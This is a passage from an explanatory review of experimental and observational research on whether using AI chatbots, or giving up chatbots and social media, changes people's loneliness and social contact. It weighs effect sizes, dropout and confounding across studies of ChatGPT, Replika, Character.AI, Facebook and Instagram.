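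How often people ate dinner alone is important evidence because it doesn't depend on how they interpret a question about companionship. A brief conversation with ChatGPT doesn't take up the time needed for dinner with someone, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the change. If the conversations did cause it, they probably affected whether people wanted company. For example, someone who has already confided in the chatbot may no longer want to confide in a friend. People still had to remember and report their dinners, but they are less likely to misremember eating several dinners alone than to change their minds about how lonely they are.

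The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it doesn't show how much lonelier people became. A trial this large can detect very small effects. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 8,000 people would finish and calculated that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. That is 0.6 of a point on the imaginary scale, a difference nobody would notice in a friend. The actual increase in loneliness could be that small or much larger.

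An average effect also hides how many people followed the instructions. The planned comparison was between everyone told to talk to AI and everyone told to carry on as usual, including people who ignored what they were told. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect. Suppose that half of the people in the first group took up the habit and became lonelier by 0.12 standard deviations, while the other half changed nothing. The average effect would be:

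0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.06 standard deviations

The effect on people who actually talk to AI every day would then be twice as large as the average. Fréget and colleagues report that socio-emotional use of AI rose substantially, so many people must have complied. Dropouts could also distort the result if the two groups lost different kinds of people. A pilot with 1,000 participants found no difference in how many dropped out of each group, which is reassuring about the procedure, but the main trial may have been different.

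A harder objection is that the trial changed two things at once. Participants had to talk to AI and also think about their personal lives every day for a month, while the control group wasn't asked to think about theirs. Spending time on their worries each evening might make some people feel worse even if they wrote them on paper. The participants also knew which group they were in, and being told to confide in a machine every day may make people notice that they have nobody else to confide in.

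A third group with a paper diary would have helped separate these possibilities. The UBC trial had a similar group, and the students who talked to Sam ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal, as we would expect if the French result came from daily reflection rather than AI. But the UBC trial can't settle the question, because its journal entries were only a sentence long, its groups were far smaller, and it had no group that did nothing. For now, the French trial is good evidence that asking ordinary adults to have daily personal conversations with AI doesn't make them less lonely, and somewhat weaker evidence that the AI itself makes them lonelier.

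### Why the trials disagree

Set side by side, the trials conflict less than their headlines do:

| Trial | Time with the chatbot | Comparison | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes, once | Talking to a person | Fell about as much |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes a day for 7 days | Answering questions | Lower just after a chat |
| UBC | A message a day for 14 days | Texting a fellow student | Higher |
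| UBC | A message a day for 14 days | Writing in a journal | About the same |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | About the same |
| Fang and colleagues | 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | About the same |
| Fréget and colleagues | A conversation a day for 28 days | Life as usual | Higher |

Much of the disagreement comes from when and how the researchers asked about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt right then, minutes after a friendly chat. At the end of a month, Fréget and colleagues asked people how often they felt left out, isolated or short of companionship. Someone can feel fine at the moment and still often feel left out.

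Some rough arithmetic shows how a chatbot could help every time and still leave people slightly worse off. Suppose each chat lowers loneliness by 6 points, as in the week-long experiment, and that the relief lasts for two of the sixteen hours a person is awake. Averaged over the day, the chat is worth:

6 × 2 ÷ 16 = 0.75 points

Now suppose that after a month of chatting, the person has one fewer dinner with friends each week because of it, and that this raises their loneliness by 1 point throughout the day. They are then 0.25 points lonelier on average. The two hours and the 1 point are invented, and different guesses would reverse the result. But the person would have trouble telling whether chatting had made them lonelier overall, because the relief comes right after the chat, while the added loneliness is spread over the week and has no obvious cause. That would also explain why people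 in the French trial found the conversations pleasant.

The results depend as much on the control group as on the timing. In the 15-minute experiment, the chatbot did much better than sitting alone, slightly better than YouTube and no better than a person. In the two-week UBC experiment, the chatbot did no better than a journal and worse than a fellow student. Which comparison is relevant depends on what someone would otherwise do. For a widower who would otherwise sit in silence, it is the group that did nothing. For a new student who would otherwise text someone from their course, it is UBC's human group, because the chatbot would be replacing a person.

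We can't be sure that the benefit fades with time, because none of these teams used the same comparison for both a short trial and a long one. De Freitas and colleagues might still have found a benefit after a month if they had kept comparing people with a control group that only answered questions, although this is unlikely because the benefit didn't build up over their week-long trial.

The trials also recruited people unlike those who seek out chatbots for company. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's App Store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. A lonely person who has picked Replika, named it and given it a history may get more from it than someone who talks to it because a study pays $110. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who had wanted to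 talk to an AI enjoyed it much more than talking to a stranger.

The difference could also go the other way. Someone with few friends has more to lose if a chatbot makes them less inclined to see those friends, and a person who likes a chatbot will talk to it for longer than ten minutes. Trials that assign people to use a chatbot provide better evidence about what would happen if the habit spread to ordinary adults than about the people who already have it.

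Finally, the conversations differed in topic. The French participants had to talk about themselves, while Guingrich and Graziano's participants could talk to Replika about anything, and many people who use ChatGPT for company mostly joke or talk about films. Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between personal and other topics, but their groups were too small to detect an effect as small as the French trial could. If the harm comes from brooding, daily chats about a subject like football may not cause it.

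### The missing comparison with forums and feeds

None of these trials assigned anyone to a forum or a social media feed. Before their 15-minute experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness. The most popular answers were social media and YouTube, and nobody mentioned an AI companion. The researchers then tested YouTube but not social media, so their claim that chatbots beat other common remedies doesn't cover social media.

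YouTube is a partial stand-in for social media. Participants could read and write comments as well as watch videos, and much of Facebook and Instagram now consists of strangers' videos too. If a chatbot conversation mostly replaces that kind of viewing, this experiment suggests that people lose nothing in the short run and may feel slightly better. But observing 37 people watch YouTube for 15 minutes doesn't show what happens to someone who stops posting in a group where other members know them.

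The UBC students assigned to write to a human were doing something closer to private messaging than to posting on a forum. Each wrote to one person they had met, who had agreed to write back. A fair test of a forum couldn't guarantee a reply. Researchers could ask people to take whatever was bothering them to a chatbot, a forum of their choice or a diary for a month, and then measure both loneliness and contact with others. The results would have to include people whose posts got no reply or an unkind one. A forum might help more than a chatbot for people who found a regular correspondent and less for everyone else, and averaging only the successful threads would hide this difference.

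## Experiments that take chatbots or social media away

Researchers can learn what happens when someone takes up a new habit by giving people a chatbot for a few weeks, but not what ChatGPT has done to someone who has relied on it for two years, because that person's life has already changed. To study established users, they can block the chatbot and see what people do instead. This design, called a deactivation experiment, first became popular in research on Facebook.

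The result of a deactivation experiment depends as much on what people do instead of using the chatbot as on the chatbot itself. Without ChatGPT, someone who asks it ten questions a day might type seven of them into a search engine, forget about two and ask a colleague one. The experiment measures the combined effect of all these changes, including the extra conversation.

A short ban can give a misleading estimate of how much human contact a chatbot has displaced. The estimate could be too low, because someone who stopped ringing friends two years ago may need more than a fortnight to start again. It could also be too high, because a person with a deadline may have to ask a colleague this week but would find other software if the ban were permanent. The people around the participants also still have chatbots. If a whole office lost ChatGPT, colleagues would have more questions of their own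 and perhaps less patience for other people's.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran the main experiment that took AI assistants away from people. Zhao explains in Dolan's *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026) that the team wanted to learn about sustained use because AI assistants were already common when they planned the study. They randomly assigned 306 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. Most participants (84.4%) said they used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

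A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices, but it couldn't detect someone using Claude on a phone. Participants who stayed off AI for the full period earned a bonus of $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. Because the study asked both groups to give up AI, it was harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected.

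The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of people they interacted with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
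| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

Mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly. According to the paper's abstract, time spent socialising rose significantly, but the detailed results are mixed. Chance could explain the average difference between the groups over the two weeks, but it could not easily explain why the gap grew by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over the fortnight. This growth suggests that people didn't seek company only because the break was new, since the gap would then probably have shrunk.

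The researchers had also considered the opposite possibility, that AI saves people time at work, which they then spend with friends. If so, people who lost AI should have worked more and had less company. Instead, they saw more people, and their working hours didn't measurably change.

### Where the extra contact came from

At the end of the two weeks, the researchers asked participants how their social interactions had changed and used a language model to group the answers. In the two-week group, 41.5% of responses described improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed interactions.

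Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. That is about 20 people, if everyone in the group who completed the final survey answered. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. The true number may be higher, because participants weren't asked about this directly and some may not have thought to mention it. More responses (18.8%) described seeking out company or spending longer in conversations. Others mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), or being more present when talking to people (8.5%).

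These answers suggest that a chatbot can reduce human contact without acting as a friend. Someone who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken, instead of asking their sister, gets the roasting time but misses anything else she might have mentioned, such as having had a bad week. The chatbot has replaced a conversation between them, even though neither would have called the question socialising.

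Zhao and colleagues then used mediation analysis to test whether extra contact explained the fall in loneliness. This method multiplies two estimates:

indirect effect = effect of the break on socialising × link between socialising and later loneliness

The researchers measured socialising one week into the break and loneliness at the end. The break's indirect effect on loneliness was −0.025 standard deviations through time spent socialising, roughly a quarter of the overall fall of 0.10, and −0.054 through satisfaction with social interactions, roughly half. These effects can't be added together, because the researchers estimated them in separate models and people who enjoy company more also tend to spend more time in it.

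The researchers randomised who took a break from ChatGPT, but not how much people socialised. Someone who met a new partner in the first week might socialise more and feel less lonely whether or not they had access to ChatGPT. Such cases strengthen the link between socialising and loneliness, which inflates the estimated indirect effect. The analysis was also exploratory, and the margin of error for time spent socialising runs from −0.057 to −0.001, which barely excludes zero. More socialising is a plausible explanation for the fall in loneliness, but the mediation analysis adds only a little evidence for it.

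### How firm the result is

The effect on loneliness is small and imprecise. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so the true effect could be between 0.01 and 0.19. On the imaginary loneliness scale, that is a tenth of a point to nearly two points. Dolan notes that the researchers chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.30. If the true effect is 0.10, an identical experiment would produce a significant result only about six times in ten.

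The researchers also departed from their registered plan by using all five surveys in their main analysis, instead of comparing loneliness at the start and end. They report that a version of the planned comparison gave estimates of similar size and direction. This is reassuring, but those estimates may not have been statistically significant.

Dropout is a bigger concern. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably because the first group had more money at stake. About 13.5% of those who finished in the two-week group were therefore "extra", in the sense that similar people would have left the other group. Suppose loneliness fell by 0.5 standard deviations more in these people than in everyone else, for reasons unrelated to AI. They would lower the group's average by:

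0.135 × 0.5 = 0.07 standard deviations

A difference of 0.5 would account for most of the result, but that is a large difference for two weeks. A difference of 0.2 would account for only 0.03. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted for dropout by giving more weight to participants who stayed but resembled those who left. This produced similar estimates, but it can only correct for characteristics the researchers measured.

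Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness and social lives, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have reported a benefit because they wanted to believe it did them good. But that would probably have led them to report being happier too, and mood didn't clearly improve.

The follow-up gives more reason for caution about self-reports. Two weeks after the break ended, people from the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the other group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed a difference of only 0.11 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. The records covered fewer people and only ChatGPT, so the reports may still be accurate. But participants may also have overestimated how much they had changed their habits.

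Loneliness at this follow-up was 0.16 standard deviations lower in the two-week group. The margin of error is about 0.13 either way, so we can't infer that the benefit had grown since the break. Only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered the survey.

Another slight puzzle is that the benefit lasted after people got their chatbots back. They may have kept asking colleagues or seeing friends, but the follow-up survey didn't measure social contact. If they went back to their old AI use and social lives, reduced contact couldn't easily explain why they were still less lonely.

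Heavy daily users didn't benefit more than lighter ones, though they should have if every minute with ChatGPT took a little time from other people. The estimated difference was almost zero, but its margin of error was nearly as large as the main effect, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Fang and colleagues had found that people who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, but Zhao's result doesn't support the idea that the extra time was the cause.

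People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. Someone who started in 2023 may have forgotten which colleague to ask for answers, unlike someone who started last month and still asks colleagues. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people had used ChatGPT, so early users may also differ in age, work or personality.

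OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no role in the study's design or analysis. A different result would have better served its commercial interests. Robert Kraut, one of the researchers, had earlier found a link between internet use and loneliness that later faded, which is a good reason to repeat this experiment before assuming that the effect will last.

### Switching off Facebook and Instagram

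Experiments on social media are larger and go back further. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. Their wellbeing improved, and they used Facebook much less after the experiment.

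After a month off Facebook, participants also put a lower price on it. This bears on Zuckerberg's argument that people generally know what is good for them, because their earlier use may have reflected habit as well as a sound judgement of the app's benefits. They weren't necessarily wrong to use it, though, since the month away also left them less informed about the news.

For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta on a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the relevant app. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 for staying off it for six weeks, while the rest could earn $25 for staying off it for the first week. Participants lost their feeds during that time but could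 still message friends on Messenger and WhatsApp.

People reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. Giving up Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result no longer met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. Averaged across the questions and both apps, the improvement was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

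Some participants let the researchers track their phone use. Those who gave up Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day but spent only 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined, so about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. Those who gave up Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day, and essentially all of that time went to other apps. The slight improvement in their mood therefore probably didn't come from spending more time with people, and may have come simply from replacing Instagram with other apps.

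The experiment didn't measure loneliness or time spent with other people. *No More FOMO*, a 2018 paper by Hunt and colleagues that Allcott and colleagues cite, reported that limiting social media reduced loneliness. But that result may not apply to giving up an app entirely, because a person who still uses it for ten minutes a day can see a friend's invitation.

Giving up Instagram had its clearest effect on women aged 18 to 24, whose mood improved by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs confirming. As in Zhao's experiment, heavier users didn't benefit significantly more than lighter ones.

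The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, quoted by Reason (2025), objected that the questions weren't clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety and that an election period reveals little about ordinary use. He also argued that the study found no reliable evidence that reducing social media use improves mental health. His objection to the measures is fair, and the effects are tiny. But the Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If election news had been the main problem, we might also expect politically engaged people to benefit more, but their benefits weren't significantly larger.

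Results from smaller trials vary widely. Allcott and colleagues compared seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated benefits ranged from 0.02 standard deviations, in a trial of 151 people, to 0.47, in a trial of 140, with a weighted average of 0.11. However, a review described by PsyPost combined the results of abstinence experiments and found no significant improvement in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. Both findings are compatible with a small benefit that is hard to detect.

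In a newer study, people used social media normally for two weeks and were then asked to cut down for one week. ICT&Health's *One-week social media pause linked to better mental well-being* reports fewer symptoms of anxiety, depression and insomnia during that week. But the study compared people only with themselves, and people who try a detox may expect to feel better.

### Comparing the two kinds of break

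The main results of the four experiments are:

| App and year | People | Time off | Mood or wellbeing | Free time and contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | 4 weeks | Improved | More time with friends and family |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | Improved by 0.060 | Mostly other apps |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | Improved by 0.041, not clearly | Other apps |
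| AI assistants, 2026 | 625 | 14 days, compared with 1 | No clear change | More people seen in person |

The figures of 0.10 for AI and 0.06 for Facebook don't show that ChatGPT does more social damage than Facebook, because the first is a change in loneliness and the second a change in mood. The Facebook figure also estimates the effect on people who actually stayed away, while Zhao's averages everyone told to stay away, including the minority who broke the rules.

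Mood is the only outcome we can compare, and the mood results don't really conflict. At Zhao's follow-up, mood in the two-week group was 0.076 standard deviations better, slightly more than the improvement from giving up Facebook. But with 442 people, the margin of error was about 0.14 either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect as small as Facebook's.

The circumstances also differed. In the autumn of 2020, the pandemic made it harder for people to go out instead of using Instagram. Zhao's participants faced no such limits, but most of them used ChatGPT for work and had to find another way to get that work done. Giving up a social media feed creates less need to ask somebody for help, because it doesn't leave people with a task they still have to finish.

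How researchers measured people's time may matter even more. Allcott and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiment, which relied on self-reports, found a larger shift to offline activities than phone tracking did in 2020. Zhao's evidence on socialising is also self-reported. Daily surveys should reduce mistakes, because people need to remember only one day, but they can't show whether participants reported a chat by the coffee machine only because they had started paying attention to such things.

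The samples also leave out many of the people who would miss these products most. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the 2020 experiments included only people willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company every night might refuse such an offer, so the results apply less well to people who feel they can't take a break than to other regular users.

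### Whether people swap chatbots for social media

If people treat chatbots and social media as substitutes, losing one should make them use the other more. Someone who can't complain to ChatGPT about a colleague might complain on Reddit instead, or scroll through videos to forget the problem.

Zhao and colleagues report changes in social contact, work and AI use, but not whether time spent on social media changed. Some participants said they spent less time on their devices during the break, which suggests that they didn't spend all the freed time on social media. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Face-to-face contact increased, but participants could have seen friends more often and still spent more time on social media.

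The Facebook and Instagram experiments also cannot show whether people would turn to a chatbot, because they took place before ChatGPT's release. People who gave up Facebook did spend about 4 extra minutes a day on Instagram, and those who gave up either app spent slightly more time on several others, including TikTok and YouTube. Someone taking part in the same experiment today might spend some of that time on ChatGPT, particularly if they had used Facebook to ask for recommendations or advice.

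*Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks. The researchers planned to collect the data throughout 2026, when many participants would also have a chatbot on their phones. The four main outcomes are knowledge of the news, exposure to online hostility, attitudes towards other groups, and wellbeing. None of these would show whether participants spent the time they saved with friends or on ChatGPT.

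## Chatbot users observed in everyday life

Most people in the experiments had not sought out a chatbot for company. To study people who did, researchers have to observe them in everyday life, but these chatbot users may have been lonelier than others to begin with.

### Which comes first, the chatbot or the loneliness

Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces this problem because it shows which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people took part, and that between 26% and 30% said they used chatbots socially at each survey. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, which helps explain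 why the share is so much higher than in polls about companionship.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more in the next, four months later. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later.

Researchers call this a lagged analysis, because it uses answers from one survey to predict answers at the next. In simplified form, it estimates two equations:

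isolation in May = a × isolation in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × isolation in January

Suppose two people feel equally isolated in January, but one confides in ChatGPT every evening and the other never does. If b is above zero, the first equation predicts that the ChatGPT user will feel more isolated in May. Their January loneliness can't explain the difference because it was the same for both. The second equation separately estimates whether lonely people go on to use chatbots more.

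The order of events still doesn't prove what caused them. A friendship that is slowly going wrong might lead someone to ask ChatGPT for advice in January and leave them isolated by May, just as a breakup could explain heavier use in the trial with OpenAI. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house or a breakup. Breakups left people feeling less connected, but none of the events led to more chatbot use. A friendship that fades over several months is harder to detect by asking about a list of events.

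Folk told 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* that the effects were small and about the same size in both directions. He also cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in chatbot use increases isolation four months later by 0.1, and isolation affects chatbot use equally strongly. The extra isolation would then increase later chatbot use by:

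0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations

That increase would add only 0.001 to isolation in the following round, so the loop would die out unless something else kept it going. Average social use of chatbots also stayed about level over the year, whereas we would expect it to rise if many people were caught in the loop.

The evidence that chatbot use leads to isolation is weaker than the evidence that isolation leads to chatbot use. Folk and Dunn found that isolation predicted later chatbot use on both of their measures, but chatbot use predicted later isolation only when they measured it with a single question, not with a broader measure of social connection. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure reflects a fairly stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use wouldn't be expected to change.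 That may be right, but answers to a single question about a passing feeling are also more likely to reflect whatever else was happening that month. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Only 979 participants, fewer than half, completed all four surveys.

### Wanting company and using a chatbot heavily

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to characters that they or other users have created. Of these adults, 237 also donated chats containing 464,687 messages. Dora Zhao and Robert Kraut, who were on the team, later worked on the experiment that took AI assistants away.

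Only 11.8% of users said companionship was their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the donated sessions and romantic role-play in 68%. Some of this is part of a fictional story, and a user who comforts a character isn't necessarily looking for comfort. Even so, asking people for their main reason misses a good deal of companionship.

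People who chose companionship as their main reason for using the site scored 0.48 points lower on wellbeing than people who used it as intensively for other reasons. Judging by the margins of error, this gap appears to be a little over a third of a standard deviation. In the same analysis, being single was associated with a score 0.47 points lower. When the researchers controlled for close ties instead of intensity of use, the companionship gap shrank to 0.22 points and was barely significant.

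Heavy use on its own did not go with lower wellbeing. Across all users, it went with higher wellbeing. We can work out the link separately for each group, as the change in wellbeing that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in intensity:

people with other main reasons: +0.30

people who mainly wanted companionship: 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

People who used Character.AI heavily for company had about the same wellbeing as people who used it lightly for company. Among people who used it for other reasons, such as entertainment, heavy users had higher wellbeing than light users. That difference may be partly an artefact, because the intensity score included questions about emotional connection, and cheerful people may give higher ratings to everything. In an analysis based on the donated chats, intensity had no significant link with wellbeing.

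The two groups differed more clearly in how confiding in the chatbot related to wellbeing. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, wellbeing scores were 0.30 points lower for each standard deviation increase in willingness to confide. Among everyone else, they were slightly higher. But only about 133 people named companionship as their main reason, and neither of these differences was significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions.

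All of this comes from a single survey, so it can't show whether chatbots lowered anyone's wellbeing. It is at least as plausible that low wellbeing led people to use chatbots. Three of the six wellbeing questions were about loneliness, support from others and belonging, so people who turn to a chatbot because they lack company will tend to score low whatever the chatbot does. Users also described troubles that began long before Character.AI existed. One recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Of the most revealing conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. A person in that state has more to confide, and would probably have low wellbeing without a chatbot too.

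### Strong and weak human ties

Zhang and colleagues also asked how many relatives and friends people felt able to talk to about private matters. Users with fewer such ties were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the site. The difference was about 3 percentage points for a person with one standard deviation fewer close ties. Single people were slightly less likely to name companionship than people with partners, perhaps because being single is a poor indicator of how many friends someone has.

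Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use among people with small social networks went with poor wellbeing. This is easy to misread. People with few close ties did have lower wellbeing, but within that group, heavier users were better off than lighter ones. The link between heavier use and wellbeing was actually stronger for them:

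one standard deviation fewer close ties than average: 0.25 + 0.11 = +0.36

one standard deviation more close ties than average: 0.25 − 0.11 = +0.14

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result differently, as a sign that close ties benefit heavy chatbot users less. The statistics fit both interpretations. Heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends, or it may matter most to people with few friends.

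For companionship in particular, the researchers found no evidence that the link between chatbot use and wellbeing depended on how many close ties people had. Isolated people who wanted companionship from a chatbot weren't doing better than isolated people who used one for other things, though we might expect them to be if chatbots made up for a lack of close ties. They also weren't clearly doing worse than well-connected people who wanted companionship from a chatbot, after accounting for the effect of the ties themselves. This gives little support to the idea that companion chatbots are especially bad for isolated people.

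A large Japanese study had more hopeful results. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that participants who used AI companions had higher wellbeing, and that this link was strongest among the loneliest. Like the Character.AI results, this is an association, and it may exist partly because lonely people who disliked AI companions stopped using them.

### Reddit posts before and after joining a Replika forum

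People's old posts can show how they were doing before they started using a chatbot, without relying on their memories. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected everything they had posted on the site in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika community. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had posted similar things before the date of that first post. The comparison group came from communities about assistants such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, films, and cute animals.

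The study used software trained on posts from mental health communities to look for signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The share of posts with signs of loneliness rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in each of the other groups. For suicidal thoughts, the difference was between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points. By another calculation in the study, the relative increase in lonely posts was 63% to 106%, which sounds much larger, probably because such posts were rare.

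Comparing people with their own past removes permanent differences between them, and the matching removes some of the others. The starting date is a bigger problem, because it marks a person's first post in a Replika community, and many people had presumably used the app before then. Some may have joined the community because they were already upset, for example when the company removed erotic role-play from the app, which distressed many users. Others may have downloaded Replika and joined the community in the same month, after a bereavement or a divorce. In either case, their language would become sadder after the starting date whether or not Replika harmed them.

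Joining a forum also changes what people write about. A newcomer to a Replika community may explain that they got the app because they had been losing friends. If such posts are counted, the software could classify that explanation as new loneliness. One of the study's positive findings, that Replika users' language became more focused on relationships, has the same problem, because writing about a Replika as a girlfriend would also raise that score.

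The study doesn't clearly show whether people withdraw from online conversation after they take up a companion chatbot. Replika users' posting rose relative to that of people interested in voice assistants, but fell relative to that of people interested in ChatGPT and similar assistants.

Yuan and colleagues interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, then three more to check that they weren't missing anything important. The interviews help explain how a chatbot might lead to withdrawal. One young woman with a partner said she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends because Replika was enough. She had tried to put human company first, but usually ended up in bed chatting to Replika instead, even though she found that it didn't understand her problems as fully as a person would have. Another participant said that family and friends complained about the time spent with chatbots. These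 accounts are more specific about cause and effect than word counts are, but the researchers recruited people through companion chatbot communities, so we can't tell from the interviews how common such experiences are.

### People who feel closest to their chatbot

People can use the same chatbot in very different ways, which averages may not show. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) used existing survey data from 467 British and American adults who talked to AI socially, and sorted them into five groups. About three-quarters of the adults had a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. The groups differed in how useful people found the AI, how rewarding and close the relationship felt, and how far they thought the AI could have feelings.

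In the table, which runs from the least attached group to the most, all scores are out of 7:

| Group | Share of users | Overlap between self and AI | Closeness and care | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
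| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The most attached users were the least lonely. They didn't generally believe that the AI had feelings, and their average rating on that question was 3.94, just below the middle of the scale. They saw the AI as useful as well as a friend, and rated it more useful than other users did.

The differences in loneliness are much less reliable than those in closeness. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in closeness and care, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The closeness questions asked how talking to the AI affected people's feelings of connection, so it isn't surprising that the most attached users scored high. The most attached group had only about 30 people, and its loneliness score differed significantly from those of just two other groups.

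Even if the most attached users are less lonely, the survey can't show that the AI is the reason. People whose AI companion disappointed them may have stopped using it or moved into a less attached group. The survey also used the three-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which respondents can count an AI as companionship.

These results fit those from Character.AI better than they first seem to. Zhang and colleagues' measure of intensity included emotional connection to chatbots, and people who scored higher on it tended to have higher wellbeing. People who wanted a chatbot mainly for company tended to have lower wellbeing. Feeling close to a chatbot may therefore be harmless or even pleasant, while needing one for company is often a sign that something else is missing in a person's life.

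### Practising for conversations with people

Some users hope that a chatbot will help them talk to people. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a widowed man whose conversations with a friend kept trailing off. He chose the fictional character most like her, practiced what he wanted to say, and found that this helped him organize his thoughts. He used the chatbot in addition to talking with his friend, and the practice might lead to a better conversation with her.

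An experiment supports this kind of use more firmly than the interviews can. The Association for Psychological Science describes how Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026) asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation later. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin.

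A chatbot that is too agreeable might leave people unprepared for a less friendly reply, but this didn't seem to affect how they rated the real conversation. The comparison doesn't show whether they needed AI, because writing down an opening sentence or trying it out on a sister might have worked equally well. The participants also already had a particular person to talk to, so the experiment doesn't show that practising with a chatbot helps someone make a first friend.

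Telling a chatbot something for the first time could be a similar kind of preparation. Yuan and colleagues' interviewees often opened up early on, because the chatbot was always available and wouldn't judge them. For someone who has never told anyone about an assault or an addiction, putting it into words may make it easier to tell a doctor or a friend. It may also bring enough relief that they never tell anyone else. The interviews don't show how often either happens. Zhang and colleagues found that confiding went with lower wellbeing among people seeking companionship, but they didn't ask whether those people had told anyone else.

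### Whether isolated users have anyone else

Most Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' survey probably had somebody they could have talked to, although not necessarily late at night or about the subject on their mind. The average score for close ties was roughly what someone would get with two relatives and two friends they could confide in, and about 60% of respondents were in a romantic relationship.

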